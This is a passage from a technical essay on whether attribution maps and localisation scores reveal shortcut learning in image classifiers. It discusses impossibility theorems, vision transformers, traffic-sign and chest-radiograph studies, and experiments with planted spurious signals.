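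An example with one pixel shows why these methods can fail. If the pixel has a brightness of 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness fixes the pixel's relevance at $f(1)-f(0)$, regardless of the values $f$ takes in between.

| How the output changes as brightness goes from 0 to 1 | Relevance | Effect of a slightly darker pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| Rises to 1 at a brightness of 0.5, then stays there | 1 | None |
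| Rises to 1 at a brightness of 0.5, then returns to 0 | 0 | Output rises |

The first two functions have the same relevance but react differently to a small change. The third has zero relevance, even though its output is very sensitive to the pixel. Linearity makes it possible to build the same functions into one pixel of a large image without changing its relevance.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output reacts to small changes in a pixel. Success has two measures, the lowest probability of a correct answer among networks whose output reacts and the lowest among networks whose output doesn't. A user who ignores the map and answers "it reacts" with probability $p$ gets $p$ on the first measure and $1-p$ on the second, which always add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading the map can guarantee a higher total, so in this sense the map is no better than random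 guessing.

Real networks may be far from the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by showing that such methods can also fail on average, in theory for a distribution of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets, some of them for image classification. Still, the theorem is about one feature of one input, so it doesn't rule out that localisation scores, averaged over many photographs, correlate with reliance on the object in the networks people actually train. But it means that completeness and linearity are no reason to expect such a correlation.

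The theorem leaves several uses of maps unaffected. Most attribution methods give correct answers for linear models. For infinitesimally small changes, the plain gradient is correct by definition, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP are unreliable even then because they also depend on how the network behaves near the baseline, far from the input. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, which is neither complete nor linear in general, but Grad-CAM has other faults. A team can also use a map only to choose which regions to test. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the network directly by changing the feature in question many times and recording the output.

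*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) separately shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Buses and roads in training photographs may well be this strongly correlated.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers make premise 1 harder to defend because they mix information between image patches from the first layer on. They represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token collects information from the others, and the network predicts the label from it. In every layer, a mechanism called attention replaces each token with a combination of all the tokens, weighted by the attention weights.

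Researchers sometimes plot these weights as an attribution map. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) consider such maps partial and insufficient evidence of how the network reaches its decision. Because of the mixing, a large weight on the token at the bus's position doesn't mean that the network used the bus.

They therefore changed the architecture to the Hindered Transformer, or HiT, in which patch tokens never receive information from each other through attention. Each layer processes every patch token separately, and only the class token collects information from them. The class token skips the further processing that would mix this information, so its final value is a sum with one term for each patch in each layer. Applying the output layer to each term gives the relevance of that patch, and the relevances add up to the class score. As with HiResCAM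 and a single fully connected layer, the map comes straight from the calculation of the score.

Jeanneret and colleagues tested HiT on six datasets, including ImageNet and collections of birds, dogs and cars. They report that its maps scored better than those of other recent interpretable transformers and of methods applied after training, in tests that insert and delete the patches marked as relevant. They describe the loss of accuracy as reasonable.

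The sum is exact, but a patch with no relevance can still affect the output. The attention weights in each layer add up to 1, so reducing one patch's weight raises the weights of others. Suppose there are only two patches, and the bus patch adds 10 times its attention weight to the score for "bus", while the road patch adds nothing. If both have a weight of 0.5, the map gives the bus a relevance of 5 and the road 0. Replacing the road with something that gets almost no attention raises the bus's weight to nearly 1 and doubles the score to about 10.

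HiT's maps are also coarser than its patches. The network averages two-by-two blocks of tokens between some of its layers, and the map divides each block's relevance equally among them. If a block contains three patches of road and one of bus, the road gets three quarters of the relevance even if only the bus patch mattered. HiT also spreads the constant terms of its calculation evenly over all the patches, so a small object receives less of this relevance than a large one, regardless of what the network uses.

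## Whether attention to the background is a fault

Suppose a faithful map shows that a classifier recognises buses partly by the road. According to premise 3, a sound classifier uses the object and not its context, so this one would be at fault. Photographs are poor for testing this premise, because nobody can break the link between buses and roads in them while keeping everything else the same. Renderings make this possible, and Sielemann and colleagues used them to break the link between traffic signs and their backgrounds.

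### Signs in matching and random surroundings

They rendered six sets of images of 82 German traffic signs. In the three correlated sets, each sign appears in its most likely surroundings according to German traffic regulations. For example, a wildlife warning appears in the countryside and a warning about children in a town. In the three uncorrelated sets, the software picks a town or countryside scene at random for every image. Each group of three has one set with only frontal views, one with moderate variation in the camera angle and one with high variation, where the sideways angle has a standard deviation of about 27 degrees. Every set has 500 training images and 600 test images per sign.

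The rendering software came from the earlier Synset Signset Germany dataset. For that dataset, Sielemann and colleagues trained a generative network on more than 200 worn signs to add realistic dirt and scratches.

The researchers trained ConvNeXt-Small, the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny and the older ResNet-50 on each set. They then computed Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM maps for 16,400 images, 200 of each sign, from the correlated frontal test set. They scored the maps by the pixel ratio, which compares the positive relevance on the sign with the relevance in the whole image.

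The background scenes also light the signs, so the sets don't separate sign from background quite as fully as they seem to. Of the 70 town scenes, 13 are at night, compared with 4 of the 70 countryside scenes. A network could therefore learn something about the surroundings from the light on the sign itself, and the pixel ratio would count that as relevance on the object.

### Pixel ratios after the two kinds of training

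The table gives the mean pixel ratio for each network.

| Network | Camera variation | Kernel SHAP, uncorrelated training | Kernel SHAP, correlated training | Grad-CAM, uncorrelated training | Grad-CAM, correlated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | None | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Medium | 0.654 | 0.633 | 0.627 | 0.588 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | High | 0.644 | 0.639 | 0.561 | 0.511 |
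| ConvNeXt-Tiny | None | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Medium | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.816 | 0.701 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | High | 0.643 | 0.629 | 0.844 | 0.767 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 | Medium | 0.736 | 0.730 | 0.915 | 0.920 |
| ResNet-50 | High | 0.737 | 0.741 | 0.920 | 0.916 |

Networks trained on matching backgrounds had lower ratios in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP and seven of nine with Grad-CAM, as one would expect if they had learned to use the backgrounds. But the effect is small with Kernel SHAP, at most 0.026, and the two methods can show changes in opposite directions. For ConvNeXt-Small on frontal views, training on matching backgrounds lowered the Kernel SHAP ratio from 0.659 to 0.633 but raised the Grad-CAM ratio from 0.547 to 0.587.

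The choice of network mattered far more. After uncorrelated training on frontal views, the Grad-CAM ratios ranged from 0.55 for ConvNeXt-Small to 0.92 for ResNet-50. The training images contained no link between background and sign for the networks to learn, so the low ratio of ConvNeXt-Small does not indicate a background shortcut. Sielemann and colleagues state that larger networks pay more attention to the background, but with Kernel SHAP, the larger ConvNeXt-Small had a higher ratio than ConvNeXt-Tiny in all six settings.

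Changing the task also affected the Kernel SHAP ratios more than changing the backgrounds did. Sielemann and colleagues trained further networks on signs of a single shape (circular, triangular or rectangular), using the correlated set with medium camera variation. On test signs of the same shape, these networks had ratios 0.03 to 0.08 higher than networks trained on all 82 signs.

Sielemann and colleagues call the effect of correlated backgrounds significant because the 95% confidence intervals are narrow, at most ±0.0035 for Kernel SHAP and ±0.0070 for Grad-CAM. These intervals measure variation between test images, not between training runs. They mention repeated training runs only for the accuracies, so each pixel ratio apparently comes from a single network.

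The table gives some idea of how much results could vary between runs. The Grad-CAM ratio of ConvNeXt-Small after uncorrelated training rises from 0.547 to 0.627 with moderate camera variation, then falls to 0.561 with high variation. There is no obvious reason why moderate variation would have this effect and high variation would not, so much of the change may be chance. If so, the reversal between 0.547 and 0.587 could be chance too. The Kernel SHAP results are more convincing as a group. If backgrounds had no effect and the nine comparisons were independent, at least eight would go in the observed direction only about 2% of the time.

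### Accuracy with and without matching backgrounds

Premise 3 implies that the networks with lower pixel ratios are worse classifiers. To check this, Sielemann and colleagues trained every network three times and tested it on both kinds of background. The table shows the results for ConvNeXt-Small on frontal views after 100 epochs, with the approximate number of errors among 49,200 test images.

| Training | Random backgrounds in the test | Matching backgrounds in the test |
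|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 99.83% (84 errors) | 99.88% (59 errors) |
| Correlated | 99.80% (98 errors) | 99.89% (54 errors) |

Correlated training gave better results on matching backgrounds for all three networks and all three levels of camera variation, but worse results on random backgrounds. So when the test backgrounds followed the same pattern as those in training, the network with more relevance on the background was usually the better classifier. From results like these, Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background isn't a fault in itself and that its value depends on what the classifier is for.

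Correlated training probably does help on matching backgrounds, but the advantage is tiny. After 100 epochs, it was between 0.01 and 0.04 percentage points, or 5 to 20 images. Sielemann and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0001 from 54 pairs of results, which overstates the evidence because each pair of training runs appears twice, once at its best epoch and once after 100 epochs.

Relying on the backgrounds did just as little harm. When the backgrounds became random, the correlated network's errors rose from 54 to 98. But the uncorrelated network's errors also rose, from 59 to 84, although it had no pattern to rely on. The random test set seems slightly harder for other reasons, so only about 20 of the correlated network's 44 additional errors can come from the mismatch between signs and backgrounds.

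All the accuracies in the study exceed 99%. Most of the signs are clear enough to recognise without their surroundings, so context could do little to help or harm accuracy. The study shows that a lower localisation score can go with higher accuracy, but not how often this happens in harder tasks, where a classifier may depend on context much more.

### A boat on the water

Relevance outside the mask is clearly a fault only when it shows that the classifier uses a shortcut. It can also mean that the classifier uses context that remains informative in the target domain, or that it uses the object's border to recognise its shape.

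In a well-known example, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that condenses small patches from the whole image into one list of numbers. On photographs of boats from PASCAL VOC 2007, the network had an average precision of 77.2% and the Fisher vector classifier had 70.9%. Their layer-wise relevance propagation maps differed much more than their precision. The network's relevance lay mostly on the boats, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly on the water below them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) adds that parts of some boats received negative relevance because they hid the water.

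Bach and colleagues expect the Fisher vector classifier to do much worse on boats out of the water. They didn't test this, but a classifier that relies on water would probably fail to recognise a boat on a trailer. Water is a shortcut if the target domain is boatyards, but it remains good evidence in harbours, where boats float and cars do not. The map would look the same in both cases, so a team needs to know how the label and the context are related in the target domain before it can call the classifier's reliance on water a fault.

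To be useful, context also has to differ between the classes. Bach and colleagues measured its importance by dividing the average relevance per pixel outside the object's box by the average inside it, so a value of 1 means that relevance is spread evenly. For the Fisher vector classifier, this ratio was high for boats and aeroplanes, and also for chairs, sofas, dining tables and potted plants, which share indoor surroundings. It was low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, which all appear in streets, so the street doesn't help to tell them apart. A team that adds a class of boats to a vehicle classifier might therefore see its localisation scores fall because the background has become useful.

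### A lung around the lesion

Context can remain informative in a new domain, as it can in chest X-rays. Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, trained networks to detect a collapsed lung and tested them on four sets of X-rays from other hospitals, older patients or both. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to one without it.

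Besides ordinary training, they tried two methods that use a mask of the affected area. Right for the Right Reasons penalises gradients outside the mask, which directly lowers the relevance there. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask and trains the network to respond to the shuffled image much as it does to the original. If context were only a source of error, both methods should help in the new hospitals.

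Neither penalising the gradients nor ActDiff improved on ordinary training, which had an average AUROC of 76.4% over the four target sets. Penalising the gradients gave 75.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. ActDiff gave 69.6%, but part of that loss is not due to domain shift, because ActDiff also did worse than ordinary training on the source domain, at 78.6% against 83.5%.

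Parmar and colleagues then drew new masks that covered the outer parts of both lungs, based on where specialists had looked while labelling the X-rays and which areas a radiologist said matter. With these masks, ActDiff's average on the target sets rose from 69.6% to 75.9%. Simply enlarging the old masks raised it only to 71.7%, so it evidently mattered which area was added.

Even with the better masks, the two methods beat ordinary training only when the training set was much larger, and then by an average of 1.35 points. With masks of the affected area alone, they did about as well as ordinary training. So the experiment supports a limited form of premise 3. Keeping a network away from irrelevant parts of the image can help, but the relevant part doesn't necessarily end at the outline of the thing named by the label.

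A localisation score would count relevance elsewhere in the lung as a fault with the original masks but as correct with the new ones. Unlike a mark that a hospital prints on its X-rays, the lung has the same meaning at every hospital.

### A triangular sign against the sky

A classifier has to compare pixels inside a sign's edge with pixels outside it to detect that the sign is triangular. An attribution map can therefore assign relevance to the sky even when the classifier uses the sky only to find the edge.

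A filter might subtract the brightness of a pixel on the sign from that of the sky pixel next to it. If the sky has a brightness of 0.9 and the sign 0.2, the output is 0.7. With a black baseline, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give the sky a relevance of 0.9 and the sign −0.2. All the positive relevance is outside the mask, so the pixel ratio is 0, even though the filter responds to the outline of the sign. If the sign is brighter than the sky, a filter that subtracts in the other direction would have all its positive relevance on the sign. The score can therefore depend on which side of the edge is brighter.

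The single-shape networks provide some evidence that outlines matter in practice. If every sign is a triangle, the outline no longer helps identify it, so the network gains less from comparing the sign with its surroundings. Sielemann and colleagues explain the higher pixel ratios this way. The rise was largest for triangular signs, between 0.06 and 0.08 for the three networks.

But training on one shape also reduced the signs from 82 to 25 and the training images from 41,000 to 12,500. A network that has to tell fewer signs apart may need less evidence from anywhere in the image. Training on 25 signs of mixed shapes would have distinguished between the two explanations.

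Triangular signs also had the lowest pixel ratios in the networks trained on all the signs. For ConvNeXt-Small after uncorrelated frontal training, the ratio was 0.62 for triangles, 0.67 for circles and 0.74 for rectangles, and the order remained the same on finer grids. A triangle fills only half of the box around it and a circle fills 79%, so the chance level alone could produce this order, and it isn't clear evidence that the networks use outlines. The comparison between single-shape and mixed training doesn't have this problem, because it uses the same test images for both.

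The sheep in PASCAL VOC are an independent example. Bach and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier used the texture of the wool, whereas much of the deep network's relevance was on the border of the animal. The network's average precision on sheep was 74.0%, against 49.6% for the Fisher vector classifier. Bach and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the network's use of shape. A tight mask around the sheep would cut through the relevance on the border and might give the better classifier a lower score.

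A team can look for this effect by scoring a narrow band around the object's outline separately. If most of the relevance outside the object is in this band, the classifier may be using the object's shape. This requires a fine-grained map. In the traffic-sign study, each superpixel was 32 pixels wide, so one superpixel could contain both the edge of a sign and a lot of sky.

### The case for penalising context

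If a team doesn't know where its classifier will be used, it can't check whether the background will still help predict the label there. A bus is in the picture whenever "bus" is the correct label, but the road may be missing. This is a reason to prefer a classifier that uses only the bus, even if it is somewhat less accurate in familiar surroundings.

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a version of this argument. They call features invariant if their relation to the label is the same in every domain. They consider every target domain that preserves this relation, with no restriction on the other features. Across these domains, the predictor with the smallest worst-case error uses only the invariant features.

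In some possible target domains, the non-invariant features are pure noise, so no predictor can do better there than the best one based on the invariant features. A predictor that uses the non-invariant features therefore can't have a better worst case, and it can have a much worse one if their relation to the label reverses.

Ignoring the background protects a classifier against unfamiliar surroundings but can lower its overall accuracy. Suppose one classifier uses only the object and is right on 80% of images in any surroundings. Another also uses context and is right on 92% of images with familiar surroundings and 50% of the others. A cautious team should choose the first, because its worst-case accuracy is 80% rather than 50%. But the second is more accurate overall if more than about 71% of the target images have familiar surroundings.

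Rojas-Carulla and colleagues find a similar trade-off for linear predictors. They let the relation between an additional feature and the label vary at random from domain to domain. If this relation is zero on average, using only the invariant features is on average at least as good as also using the additional one. If the relation tends to go in one direction, their result guarantees an advantage only when the domains differ enough.

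Experiments also support steering classifiers towards the object. Zunino and colleagues' guided networks gained about 1.3 percentage points on average over six unseen domains. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, briefly retrained vision transformers with relatively few images and masks. The masks can come from another vision transformer rather than being drawn by hand. The training lowered the relevance of the background, raised the relevance of the object and encouraged confident answers. They report a marked improvement under domain shift, but because the method changes three things together, the improvement may not come only from the lower relevance of the background.

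The theorem supports premise 3 only if the invariant features are the ones on the object, and often they are not. The colour of a bus may differ between cities, and the lung around a lesion, which is outside the mask, means the same thing in different hospitals. A team also cannot verify from source images alone that a feature will stay invariant in the target domain, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge. Penalising everything outside the mask is therefore a guess about which features will stay invariant, though it may be a reasonable one for many everyday objects.

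### Small and blurred objects

Ignoring context hurts recognition most when the object itself provides little evidence. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) measured this with 2,259 photographs from COCO. People saw either the whole photograph or only the box around the object. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and they typed a word for the object at a marked position.

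For the smallest objects, 16 to 32 pixels across in an image 1,280 pixels wide, people named 14% correctly from the box alone. Seeing the whole photograph made them 4.7 times as accurate, or about two thirds correct. For the largest objects, 224 to 288 pixels across, they named 67% correctly from the box alone, and the whole photograph made them only 1.1 times as accurate. With context, a neural network that Zhang and colleagues designed for the task was 2.5 times as accurate on the smallest objects and 1.05 times as accurate on the largest.

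The network had trained only on whole photographs, so a box without its surroundings was unfamiliar to it. This unfamiliarity could account for some of its improvement with context, but not for why the improvement was so much greater for small objects. Moderately blurring everything around the object did not detectably change people's accuracy, and only heavy blurring removed the benefit of context.

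Blurring the object should make context more useful, as shrinking it does, because both remove detail. The sheep example is slight evidence for this. Bach and colleagues think the deep network did not use the wool partly because the texture was hard to detect in low-resolution images. When texture is lost, a classifier has to rely on something else, such as the outline or the surroundings.

In Syn2Real, a classifier moves from renderings to photographs, where vehicles can be much smaller, so context is more useful. A network that adapts well may learn to use the road to recognise a distant bus, which would lower its localisation score on those images. A team can check for this by grouping the photographs by object size. If the score falls only for small vehicles, and accuracy on them rises, a plausible explanation is that the network is using helpful context.

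### Learning how to use context in the target domain

The choice between using context and ignoring it can be revised after training. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) describes Stable Feature Boosting, a method that keeps unstable features, whose relation to the label changes between domains. It uses unlabelled images from the target domain to learn how to use these features in that domain.

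Suppose a classifier has to tell boats from buses and a reliable part of it uses only the object. Its answers on the target photographs serve as provisional labels. The method then learns how well the context predicts these labels and corrects for their errors. If $\hat Y$ is the provisional label, $Y$ the true one and $X_U$ the context, the correction is

$$\Pr[Y=1\mid X_U]=\frac{\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid X_U]+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}$$

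where $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are the shares of provisional labels that are correct for each class. Suppose 75% are correct for both boats and buses, and 70% of the photographs with water have the provisional label "boat". The true share of boats among them is then (0.70 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.90. Water is a better guide to the label in this domain than the object-based answers that revealed it.

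The correction assumes that, for a given true label, the provisional labels are wrong equally often in every kind of context. Small, distant boats could violate this assumption, because they are hard to recognise and mostly appear on open water. The object-based part must also do better than chance in the target domain and give realistic probabilities.

The main test used red and green digits, as Medina and colleagues did. The colours predicted the label in both domains, but in different ways. Ordinary training reached 27.9% accuracy in the target domain. Using only the stable features gave 70.6%, and learning how to use colour in the target domain raised this to 88.1%. A network trained on labelled target images reached 89.9%. A localisation score would not have shown any of the improvement, because the stable features and the colour both lie on the digit.

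The method also helped on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where it added 2.1 to 2.9 percentage points to the accuracy of the stable features alone. It isn't clear how much of this gain came from context and how much from unstable features on the objects. On a set of medical images, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning.

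## Which shortcuts a map reveals and which it hides

A classifier can ignore the background and still fail in the target domain, because a shortcut can lie on the object itself. Premise 4 is that no shortcut does, but a localisation score can't test that premise, because the score measures where the relevance lies and not which property the classifier used there.

### Yellow buses and red buses

Suppose all the buses in the source domain are yellow and all the trucks are red. On a screen, pure yellow consists of full red light and full green light, while pure red has no green in it. Let $r$ and $g$ be the average brightness of the red and green channels over the vehicle, each from 0 to 1. A classifier that ignores the background could then compute

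$$\text{bus score} = r + 2g, \qquad \text{truck score} = 2r$$

In the source domain, the classifier gives a yellow bus a score of 3 for "bus" and 2 for "truck", and a red truck a score of 1 for "bus" and 2 for "truck", so it is always right. In the target domain, all the buses are red, and it classifies every one as a truck.

The maps don't reveal the problem, because all the relevance for "bus" lies on the vehicle in both domains. Mass accuracy is therefore 1 before and after the shift. If the vehicles are evenly painted, the pointing game, rank accuracy and IoU scores are also perfect. A map for the wrong answer, "truck", doesn't help either, because it also covers the bus. With a black baseline, the total Integrated Gradients relevance for "bus" would fall from 3 to 1, but this total is the class score, which the team already has.

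Integrated Gradients does provide one clue in this example, because it assigns relevance to each colour channel separately. On a yellow bus, the green channel gets two thirds of the total. But the team loses this clue by merging the channels before scoring.

An object's position can also be a shortcut. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of moons and stars in which each shape usually appears in one particular quadrant of the training image. A network could learn the quadrant instead of the shape, but it would still have to find the object, so its attribution map could well highlight the moon or star.

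### Shortcuts without a place of their own

Unlike the paint on a bus, which is part of the object, blur, lighting and rendering style usually affect the whole image. They are also among the most common differences between domains.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports a typical case from Camelyon17, a collection of microscope slides. The training slides come from three hospitals and the test slides from a fourth, and hospitals differ in how they stain and collect tissue. A standard classifier was right on 95.2% of slides from the familiar hospitals but only 78.3% of those from the fourth. If staining differences explain part of this drop, no mask can separate the stain from the evidence of disease, because the stain colours the diseased cells and everything around them.

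The relevance in a faithful map can even move when the shortcut stays the same. Suppose a classifier uses image sharpness, which it measures at the strongest edges. In a rendering with a plain background, those edges are on the vehicle, so the relevance is there and the localisation score is high. In a street photograph, signs and windows also have strong edges, so the relevance spreads to them and the score falls. A team would conclude that the classifier had started to use the background, although it measures the same property in both domains.

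Barsbey and colleagues also work with datasets in which the shortcut covers the evidence. One has coloured digits, as in the experiment by Medina and colleagues. In another, the type of corruption applied to a photograph correlates with its label. They write that attribution methods aren't reliable for such cases, and they measure the response of individual neurons instead.

### Text markers on chest radiographs

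Maps are much more useful when the shortcut is in a different part of the image from the object. The best-known example is from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and examined what they had learned.

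The training data made shortcuts almost inevitable. The positive images were 408 radiographs that other researchers had gathered from publications and websites, while the negative images came from a collection of 112,120 radiographs from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis. The networks did very well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

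DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for this drop. The drop was as large in simpler networks. Some patients in the Spanish data had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs, so the researchers relabelled the images to count as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the drop remained.

They then computed maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images, in this case COVID-negative radiographs from the training set. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the markers for the left and right sides of the body, arrows, the edges and corners of the image, and the diaphragm. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in any of these other places. A localisation score using a lung mask would probably have been low, which in this case would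 have been a correct warning.

Like Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients favours places where the image differs from the baseline, such as the markers, so the maps alone would not have settled whether the classifier relied on them. DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive image's fell by 5.63. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, only four raised the negative image's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's odds more.

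This shortcut was easy to find because the markers are small and lie outside the lungs, and anyone who sees relevance on a letter "L" knows that it has nothing to do with the disease. Finding it still took many images. In a 2021 University of Washington Allen School account of the work, Janizek remarks that a network can seem to behave well on a handful of radiographs and that the problems only become clear over many. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* adds that shortcuts from text and patient positioning are not limited to COVID-19 or to particular architectures.

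Other shortcuts in radiographs have no separate location for a map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests single properties of radiographs and reports that sharpness and contrast separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early public collection. It found no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals. If a network used the sharpness of the lungs, its relevance would fall on the lungs, exactly where a radiologist would want it, so the map would hide the shortcut.

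Some shortcuts also still work at another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex from radiographs taken elsewhere. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a network that uses sex will do fairly well in both. They conclude that testing on outside data isn't enough to rule out shortcuts. That is a good reason to look at more than accuracy, but a map may not help either, because a reader who sees relevance on the chest can't tell from it that the network inferred the patient's sex.

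A popular family of domain adaptation methods trains a network to ignore which source an image came from. In these data the source and the diagnosis coincide, so a network that couldn't tell the sources apart couldn't tell sick patients from healthy ones. DeGrave and colleagues therefore rule out such methods for this problem.

### Signals that researchers planted

DeGrave and colleagues suspected shortcuts before they computed any maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also expose a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

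The researchers deliberately added shortcuts to the training images for three tasks, which were estimating bone age from hand radiographs, grading arthritis in knee radiographs, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They gave the images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty, one of three signals: a small hospital tag with the letters "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

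They tested whether a network relied on the signal by adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the planted class. They kept networks for which more than 85% of the images switched and compared them with normal networks for which fewer than 10% did.

They tested four attribution methods and compared maps by structural similarity (SSIM), also used in the randomisation tests. They compared the maps with an ideal map, which has relevance only on the planted signal. They also compared the maps of the two kinds of network on images without the signal. If those maps look alike, a person who inspects clean images gets no warning of the shortcut. The table gives the results for bone age.

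| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: network that relies on it, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: normal network, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: network that relies on it, against the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Tag: the two networks on images without it | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
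| Blur: the two networks on images without it | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The maps matched the ideal map fairly well for the tag and poorly for the blur. But they also put relevance on the tag when the network didn't use it. In the dog task, the plain gradient's maps for the normal network were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than those for the network that relied on the tag (0.71). Relevance on a suspicious object is therefore a reason to test the network, as DeGrave and colleagues did, but it doesn't by itself prove that the network uses a shortcut.

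The result for blur needs some caution. The ideal map for the tag is a small patch, but for blur it is presumably the whole background. A network may detect blur from a few edges, and a faithful map would then mark only those edges and match the ideal map badly. The appendix also has a second table for blur, where what looks like the same measure is between 0.49 and 0.92, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Adebayo and colleagues do cite independent support from *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* By their summary, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) altered datasets to control which features a network depends on, and also found attribution methods ineffective for signals that people can't easily see.

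Adebayo and colleagues' numbers don't quite establish their conclusion that the maps fail to reveal the shortcut in images without the signal. By their rule of thumb, an SSIM between 0.2 and 0.4 means weak similarity, so for three of the four methods the maps of the two networks differed a good deal. The maps of two normal networks with different starting points might differ just as much, but they don't report that comparison.

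#### What people concluded from the maps

In the second part of the study, 200 people rated dog-breed networks by how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Some saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw influence functions, which list the training images that mattered most for a prediction, or TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user names. A control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

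| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Network with shortcut, no warning | Network with shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who saw TCAV scores and received the warning rejected the network with the shortcut. People with SmoothGrad maps rated it one point below the normal network, with or without the warning. A one-point difference evidently doesn't mean much here, because the control group that received the warning rated the network with the shortcut one point above the normal one.

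Adebayo and colleagues conclude that to confirm a visible shortcut with an attribution map, the user has to explain images that contain the shortcut, and explain the class it goes with. The transfer check usually scores target-domain images, which may not contain it. If the renderings of buses all carry a small watermark and the photographs don't, no map of a photograph can put relevance on the watermark, even though the classifier may do badly on photographs because the watermark is missing. A team therefore also needs to inspect maps of source images, where the shortcut is present.

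### What a second network can read from the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that SSIM is a poor basis for such conclusions. They made up perfect heatmaps for networks with a planted stripe and compared them with pure noise. In the first comparison in the bone-age table, the perfect maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had reported an SSIM close to zero for random images, so the two groups probably scaled their maps differently. This is a reason to give absolute SSIM values little weight.

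Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted signal and 100 that did not, and computed each network's maps with Integrated Gradients. They then trained the classifier on the maps of 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind a map came from. Its accuracy on the maps of the remaining 60 networks is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is chance. The images were simple shapes from two synthetic datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes, and the signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image.

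| Signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes without the signal | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other classes without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the second classifier was almost always right, even for noise, which has no location, and even for images from unrelated classes that did not contain the signal. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would have let a person reach the same answers. So a map can contain information about a shortcut that neither its reader nor a localisation score detects.

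A team with only one network can't easily use this information. To train the second classifier, the researchers needed maps from 140 networks whose shortcut they already knew, and they had to train a new classifier for each signal. The method therefore detects a known shortcut in a new network, which is less than the paper suggests when it discusses unknown correlations. The second classifier was also nearly perfect on unrelated images, so it may be recognising some general difference between the two groups of networks, such as how noisy their gradients are, rather than the use of the signal. Both datasets are also far simpler than photographs.

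### The right outline with the wrong name

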